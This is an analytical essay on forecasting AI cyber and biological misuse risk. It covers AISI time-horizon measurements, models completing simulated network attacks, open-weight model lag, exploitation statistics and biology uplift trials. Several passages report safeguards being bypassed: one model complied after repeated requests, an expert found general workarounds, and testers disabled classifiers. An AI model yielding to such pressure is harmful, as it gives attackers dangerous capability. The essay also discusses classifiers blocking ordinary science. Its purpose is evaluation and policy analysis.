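AISI borrowed the time-horizon method from METR and applied it to hacking. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the measurement has five steps:

1. Collect self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website or a compiled program. The longest takes a human expert about 12 hours.
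2. Give each task a human time. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.
3. Run each model on every task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.
4. Use the success rates to estimate the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes.
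5. Fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, and calculate the doubling time from it.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of AI models on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls an upper bound. The horizon at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks over the same period imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

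Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, independently estimated a similar doubling time, roughly five months, from five public benchmarks. But he put the 50% horizon of the best models in June 2025 at six minutes, about a tenth of AISI's figure. He gave each model only one attempt and used different tasks. At AISI's faster rate, the horizon takes about 16 months to grow tenfold. An assessor who relies on demonstrated capability therefore depends on the current level, which is where the two estimates differ most.

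### One year of growth under each rule

A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The table applies this formula to both of AISI's estimates and to a no-change forecast. Its last two columns start from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon.

| Rule | Growth in a year | Horizon after 7 months | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
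| Doubling every 8 months | 2.8 | 29 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 5.9 | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |

Seven months after Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

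Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes. Part of that gap existed from the start, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time. But even if the best model had completed tasks three times as long, the faster trend would have reached only two and a quarter hours by April 2026.

The size of the jump is uncertain because there were only six tasks. A model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length would still have a one in 20 chance of solving six chosen at random. AISI says it cannot tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and warns that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

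That warning applies to extending the curve for years. It doesn't support the no-change forecast, which was the least accurate of the three. The eight-month trend was the next worst, partly because it gave weight to the slower progress of 2023 and 2024. Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories gave better forecasts of technology costs, but here the shorter history did better because the pace had changed.

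### Attacks on simulated networks

Short tasks leave out much of what an intruder has to do, such as planning, moving between machines and recovering from mistakes. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections and a planted 32-step attack route. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending.

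In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole simulated attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be chance. But the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

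AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find one the designers did not intend. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it.

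| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable in this one network, since a model with a true success rate below 78% would do so less than one time in 20. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer.

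The results are weaker evidence about real companies, partly because the network had no security staff. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it also had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started inside the network. "The Last Ones" also starts inside, so neither range shows whether a model can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

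Unlike AISI's testers, ordinary customers get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI gives the more permissive version only to security users it has approved, so a customer cannot simply repeat the test. Anyone who stole the model could repeat it, and so could a state that had built an equally capable one.

A result that jumps from no successes to complete success also makes progress look more sudden than it was. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest class. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break into Zero Energy alone gave no warning that the next model would succeed, but its scores on Irregular's challenges showed partial skill that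 could improve in the next model.

### How the test budget changes the score

AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Earlier models mostly got stuck, so letting them run longer added little, but that changed with the models of late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with Irregular in which newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

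AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points, and with a budget of *B* million tokens the success rate is:

5% + 5.4% × log₂(*B*/2)

At 10 million tokens the same model would succeed about 18% of the time. Raising its success rate from 30% to 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so the longer run would cost about $250 at the same price per token. That is expensive for a laboratory repeating hundreds of tasks many times, but not for an attacker with one valuable target. The pattern may not continue that far, and METR's results suggest that it does not hold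 for all software tasks.

A low score can therefore reflect a small token limit as much as a weak model, just as GPT-4 Turbo's first score reflected poor scaffolding. AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their time horizons, which keeps results comparable from year to year but understates what the models can do. The limit understates newer models the most because they benefit most from extra tokens. Without it, models now succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

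An assessor needs both kinds of test, because a fixed budget is better for measuring a trend and a budget as large as an attacker would pay for is better for finding out what existing models can do. An assessment that says a capability has not been demonstrated should state the budget used in testing.

### The lag of open-weight models

Attackers who cannot get past a company's safeguards can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag by matching open-weight models with closed models that had similar scores and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was four to seven months behind. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. For open-weight models released between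 January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The lag varies with the test. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and that Moonshot later released its weights. Mythos Preview had first completed the range only about three months earlier, though it succeeded more often. Kimi K3 was much further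 behind at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

One success in ten attempts may still be enough for an attacker. At $46 a run, each success would cost $460 on average. In a real network, however, each failed attempt might alert the defenders, and AISI's ranges have no penalty for setting off an alarm.

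If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, tests of closed models roughly indicate what anyone will be able to run without safeguards about half a year later. An assessment limited to demonstrated capabilities could then work reasonably well for a six-month window, if it included tests of closed models with the safeguards off. For a two-year window, those tests would cover less than a third of the period. AISI also cautions that the lag it measured does not show whether open-weight developers will repeat the large jumps of April 2026.

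### Whether the alarm about Mythos Preview was justified

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely and at first gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had similar scores and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and reached different conclusions about two skills: writing exploits for known flaws and finding new ones.

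Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for exploits. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

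The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million of credits from Anthropic, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

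The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, thinks Mythos Preview was hardly a jump in cyber capability. On the benchmark it cites in *The AI Security Landscape*, the best models at the start of 2026 scored around 80% and Mythos Preview scored 93%, only slightly above the projection for that date. That 13-point gain cut the failure rate by nearly two-thirds, from about 20% to 7%.

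Both analyses support extrapolating from the trend over assuming that capabilities will stay at their current level. Mythos Preview arrived about when the trend implied, according to the Forum, or seven months early, according to Epoch AI. Even if Epoch AI is right, an assessor who extrapolated would have expected its skill with exploits by about November 2026, while one who expected no change would not have planned for it at all. Sceptics have a better case when they question whether the skill has led to more harm.

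### Reported flaws and exploited flaws

Software makers and researchers publish most known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, where each one gets a CVE number. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* counts 48,196 new entries in 2025. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

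Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, equal to 1.8% of the number published that year. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 495 additions for the first half of 2026, or 1.4%, compared with 1.9% in the first half of 2025. Clubic reported in November that the share had stayed near 1.4%.

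If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays constant, the number exploited also doubles. In the table, figures marked "implied" are calculated from the other two in the same row.

| Period | Flaws published | Newly exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,196 | 884 | 1.8% (implied) |
| January to June 2026 | about 35,000 (implied) | 495 | 1.4% |
| January to mid-November 2026 | about 100,000 | about 1,400 (implied) | 1.4% |

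The number of flaws that attackers began exploiting each month rose 12%, from 74 in 2025 to about 82 in the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws published each month rose by nearly half. A forecast of no change in exploitation would have been quite accurate up to that point.

If the share really held at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws rose from 495 in June to 1,400 in mid-November. That is about 200 new ones a month, well over twice the earlier pace of 82. If the pace had instead stayed the same, the share would have dropped to about 0.9%. Because the estimate of 1,400 comes from multiplying two rounded figures, it is a reason to look for the actual count, not a measurement of harm.

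The 884 exploited flaws that VulnCheck added in 2025 include older ones that attackers had only just begun to use. Of the flaws published in 2025, attackers had exploited 422, or about 1%, by the end of the year, according to CyberScoop. A surge in reports lowers this share even if attackers are as active as before, because researchers publish new flaws faster than attackers start using them. Neither count measures how many victims attackers reached through each flaw.

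### Why exploitation has risen less than capability

Attackers may not have had the best tools yet. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, at best matched closed models from February. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, equivalents of the April models would appear between August and November 2026, too late to affect the data for the first half of the year.

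AI has also helped defenders, who used it to find and report many of the catalogue's new entries before attackers did. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with AI help, attackers have exploited 14, or 1.3%, almost the same share as for all flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic's programme for defenders had reported over 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published entries and attackers had exploited one. At the general rate, the expected number would be about two of the 126, so the sample is too small to show that the programme's findings are less likely to be exploited. These counts also don't show whether attackers used AI to exploit the flaws.

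A third possibility is that attackers already had more exploits than they could use. VulnCheck found over 14,000 exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, yet attackers used only 422 of those flaws that year. Much of this exploit code does not work, especially when AI wrote it, so the real surplus is smaller. Even so, if criminals leave most available exploits unused, a model that writes better ones will not increase attacks in proportion. Such a model would matter more against well-defended targets, where working exploits are scarce.

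Some of the increase may go uncounted. A flaw joins VulnCheck's list only after someone notices an attack and reports it, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password leaves no CVE to count. But undercounting lowers the measured growth rate only if observers miss a larger fraction over time. If exploitation had doubled while the count rose by 12%, the fraction detected would have fallen by 44%. AI could help attackers hide, but nobody has shown an effect of that size.

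These explanations lead to different predictions. If attackers were limited mainly by access to strong models, the number of newly exploited flaws should rise as open-weight models catch up with the models of April and then November 2026. If attackers already had more exploits than they needed, the number should stay near 80 a month even after models that strong are free to download.

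## Biological misuse: tests of uplift and early safeguards

Biological attacks, unlike software exploits, are too rare to show a trend, so researchers test for uplift directly. They give one group of people an AI system and the internet, give a comparison group only the internet, and see which group does better on tasks related to making a biological weapon. In 2024 these tests found little or no uplift. By spring 2025 AI models were outscoring virologists on a written test, and two companies soon added safeguards without proof that they were necessary. A large laboratory trial that summer found no significant uplift.

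### The 2024 studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. The teams with AI produced slightly less viable plans, according to DailyAI, and no team produced a workable one. RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

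Twelve teams are too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Under the usual 5% test, a comparison of two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations. With four teams in one group and eight in the other, that is 1.7 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average student and one just inside the top 5%.

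OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, also published in January 2024, was larger. Its participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, worked alone to find information an attacker would need. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift", and neither gain was statistically significant by its standard.

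Critics objected to that standard. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains that OpenAI had applied a correction that changed which results counted as significant. Such corrections reduce the risk of false alarms when researchers make many comparisons, but they also make real effects harder to detect, so a study of danger is more likely to miss a real threat. With about 25 biologists in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations without a correction. If the correction made the test ten times as strict, the difference would have to be 1.0 standard deviations.

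RAND's teams used models that refused some requests, so the exercise partly measured the safeguards. OpenAI gave its biologists a research version of its model that refused less, which may be one reason the biologists gained more than the students. Walsh adds that even "mild uplift" may be an overstatement, because finding information is only part of creating a threat.

An assessor limited to demonstrated capabilities would have concluded in early 2024 that AI added no measurable biological risk. That was probably accurate for the models then available, although neither study could rule out a moderate effect. Mouton warned that the result might not hold for later models.

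### A written test that AI passed early

OpenAI's o3 outperformed nearly all experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. A correct answer must identify every true statement in a list, so random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored 43.8%.

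*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. By the time the institute published the survey results in July 2025, tests of o3 indicated that it had already done so. Anyone who planned around either the 2024 studies or the experts' forecasts would have underestimated o3.

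The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If AI gained several capabilities, including that one, the estimate rose to 1.5%. These estimates suggest that the risk should have increased fivefold when o3 came out, but later forecasts do not show this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people that began after o3's release. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The second group contained more superforecasters, who tend to give lower estimates. Even so, people may well treat a test score as alarming while it is hypothetical and find reasons to discount it once a model has achieved it.

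GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to convert test results into expected deaths from attacks by lone individuals. The method makes its assumptions explicit, but its estimates are still judgements, as are the answers of the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to unverifiable probabilities applies to all these figures.

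### Two decisions made without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company requires them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. It had ruled out this danger for every earlier model but could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4.

Part of the evidence was a small trial in which people without specialist training wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that company trials of this kind had very few participants, perhaps 8 to 10.

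OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and run programs for its user. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution.

In April, o3 had outscored the virologists on a written test. That result gave assessors who accepted such tests a reasonable case for both decisions, but those who accepted only proof that novices could do more with AI would have rejected them.

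Both companies use classifiers, additional models that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological content, but these sometimes block ordinary science too. When Anthropic's researchers tested an earlier version on typical use of Claude, it refused an extra 0.38% of requests, about one in 260, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals is probably larger for biologists, since most users never ask about viruses. Both companies exempt some vetted researchers, but a student or a small laboratory may struggle to get approval.

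The early safeguards helped, but only partly. AISI tested the biological safeguards of two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second. A novice would presumably take much longer, but a determined one could also switch to a less protected model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, though few of them had used Opus 4.

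### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, began a much larger trial on 26 June 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without help for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, and the AI models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

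The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

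The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached each of the 22 intermediate steps except one. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran that analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main outcome.

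A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared employees who had an AI reasoning model with others who had only the internet. None of the ten participants had laboratory experience, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of the Active Site trial before the results were known. The table shows the median forecasts, and the ratios come from dividing those medians.

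| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

An assessor who expected AI to be no more useful in the laboratory than it had been for planning in 2024 would have predicted a ratio of about 1. That prediction is more accurate than that of any group of forecasters in the table, and closer than the overall median to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

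Although the trial was too small to show whether AI helps, it did show that most forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. At the 16% that superforecasters predicted, it would have been about one in 280. The virologists' predictions were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

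Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although 30 of them did not change their estimate and nine raised it. They predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, which is close to predicting no change. They said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of people without it did.

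Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, so the result also bears on Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to it. The trial showed no sign that Opus 4 made novices more likely to complete the core tasks. For that model alone, the safeguards look more like an unnecessary precaution than one that narrowly averted harm. But the trial could not rule out a doubling of the novices' completion rate, and Anthropic could not have waited for the result without delaying the model's release by months.

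### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

Zhang and colleagues found far more uplift on written and computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices questions from eight collections of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Experts had also been tested without AI on four of the collections, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The design was weaker than Active Site's because ten participants did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with AI and without it, and everyone knew which condition they were in.

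AISI also found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan that the internet-only group had. The ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

| Study | What novices did | Measure | AI compared with internet only | 95% interval |
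|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and computer tasks | Accuracy | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
| AISI | Wrote a laboratory plan | Odds of a feasible plan | 4.7 | 2.8–7.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | Completion rate | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | Typical laboratory task, pooled | Success rate | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The age of the models cannot explain the difference between Zhang's and Hong's results. Both teams published in February 2026, and both gave participants o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for at least part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

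A better explanation is that the studies measure different things. A written test measures whether someone can get the right answer from a model. In a laboratory, a novice must also know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the procedure by hand. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices also used AI poorly. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than people using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

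AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship on the one task with enough successes to check. Even where heavier users do better, the reason may be their persistence rather than the model's help.

The laboratory trial probably understates the real danger in some ways and overstates it in others. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and were not allowed to study at home. But they were given equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project.

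In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used participants' conversations and notebooks to test the common assumption that poor bench skills were the main obstacle. They examined the task that depended most on planning, which 60 people with AI reached. The original analysis recorded 56 of them as having chosen the right materials, but many had requested several options, only some of them right, and only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, not the 21% implied by the original figures.

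If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic because those who chose a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest. It still matters for forecasting because better models can avoid giving bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. If they are right, the forecasters who expected a success rate of only 7% in 2026 may have overcorrected.

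Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to harm need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI succeeded at one task that experts had expected to require hands-on teaching. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, even with everything supplied.

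### The age of the evidence

OpenAI released o3 ten months before Hong and colleagues published their trial, and Anthropic released Opus 4 nine months before. GPT-5 was available only for the trial's last two weeks. An assessor who cited the trial in February 2026 as the latest demonstrated capability was therefore describing models from the previous spring. At a doubling time of seven months, the AI time horizon grows about 2.4-fold in nine months.

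This delay is hard to avoid. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organiser suggests running a trial about every six months to check the faster written tests. A company would accept some extra risk between trials, then tighten its safeguards if the next result was bad. That works only if the company can still change the safeguards, which it cannot do once it has released a model's weights.

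He also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because classifiers take months to build. Early use helps engineers reduce the number of legitimate questions the classifiers block. This is a good argument for building and testing safeguards early, but a weaker one for imposing them on every user before there is evidence of danger, since a company could test them on a small share of its traffic.

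Larger tests before release are possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested an unreleased model with 527 teams of non-experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people. If the teams were divided evenly among the four subjects and three experimental groups, each group would have about 44 teams per subject. By the earlier formula, comparing two groups of that size can detect a difference as small as 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for RAND's twelve teams.

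### Assessments in late 2026

Models have kept improving on written tests, but recent progress has been uneven. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test with its classifiers off. That is 17 percentage points above o3's score 19 months earlier but only about three above GPT-6 Astra's. The new model did slightly better than its predecessor on one other biology test and worse on two. SecureBio saw no distinct step change, whereas AISI found a jump in the same model's hacking ability.

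OpenAI likewise rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity, but still "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A prediction in July 2025 that the biological rating would not change would have been right for the 16 months since. But the levels are broad, so a model can improve a great deal without moving up.

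Companies now pay more attention to what AI does for trained scientists. In a trial Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but no plan was fully viable. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two OpenAI tests, one of whether a model can predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments and one of how much simulated laboratory work it can do by itself. If machines can eventually do that work in real laboratories, a novice's lack of practical skill will matter less.

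In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic chose the cases, and they do not show how common such use is or whether anyone intended harm. But they involve trained scientists, whereas the laboratory trials studied beginners.

British officials include expected capabilities in their assessments. Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5, warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) considered specialised AI tools that developers keep partly secret to prevent misuse. The institute expects general AI agents to become better at recreating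 these tools from published descriptions, which could make the secrecy ineffective.

In December 2026, an assessor restricted to demonstrated capabilities could reach very different conclusions depending on which evidence they used. AI has outscored virologists on a written test since April 2025, but nobody has shown in a laboratory that it makes novices significantly more likely to complete the core steps of making a virus. The published laboratory trials have all recruited beginners, so the evidence is thinnest for people with laboratory experience, who are probably the first whom AI could help to do something dangerous.

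## What acting too late and acting too early cost

Anthropic added its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, and the later laboratory trial produced no evidence that it was. The decision may still have been right, because a safeguard that imposes little burden can be worth having against an unlikely harm. Officials need to know the burden as well as the probability, since a very burdensome safeguard may not be worth having even when the harm is likely.

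### The cost–loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule to work out when a farmer should protect a crop from frost. Protection costs *C* whether or not the frost comes. Without it, the farmer loses *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when:

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a group of hospitals could replace its old software for £1 million, which would prevent a £20 million loss if criminals attacked. *C*/*L* is 5%. An assessor who bases the estimate on what AI systems can do today puts the chance of an attack over the next two years at 1%, while one who extrapolates the trend puts it at 15%.

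| Estimated chance of attack | Expected loss without protection | Cost of protection | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.2 million | £1 million | Do nothing |
| 15% | £3 million | £1 million | Protect |

If the true figure is 15%, an official who follows the anchored estimate loses an extra £2 million on average. If it is 1%, an official who follows the trend wastes £0.8 million. An official who cannot tell which estimate is right can average the two, weighting each by its chance of being right. The average passes 5% once the trend-based estimate has a 29% chance, so the hospitals should protect themselves at that point even though the anchored estimate is probably correct.

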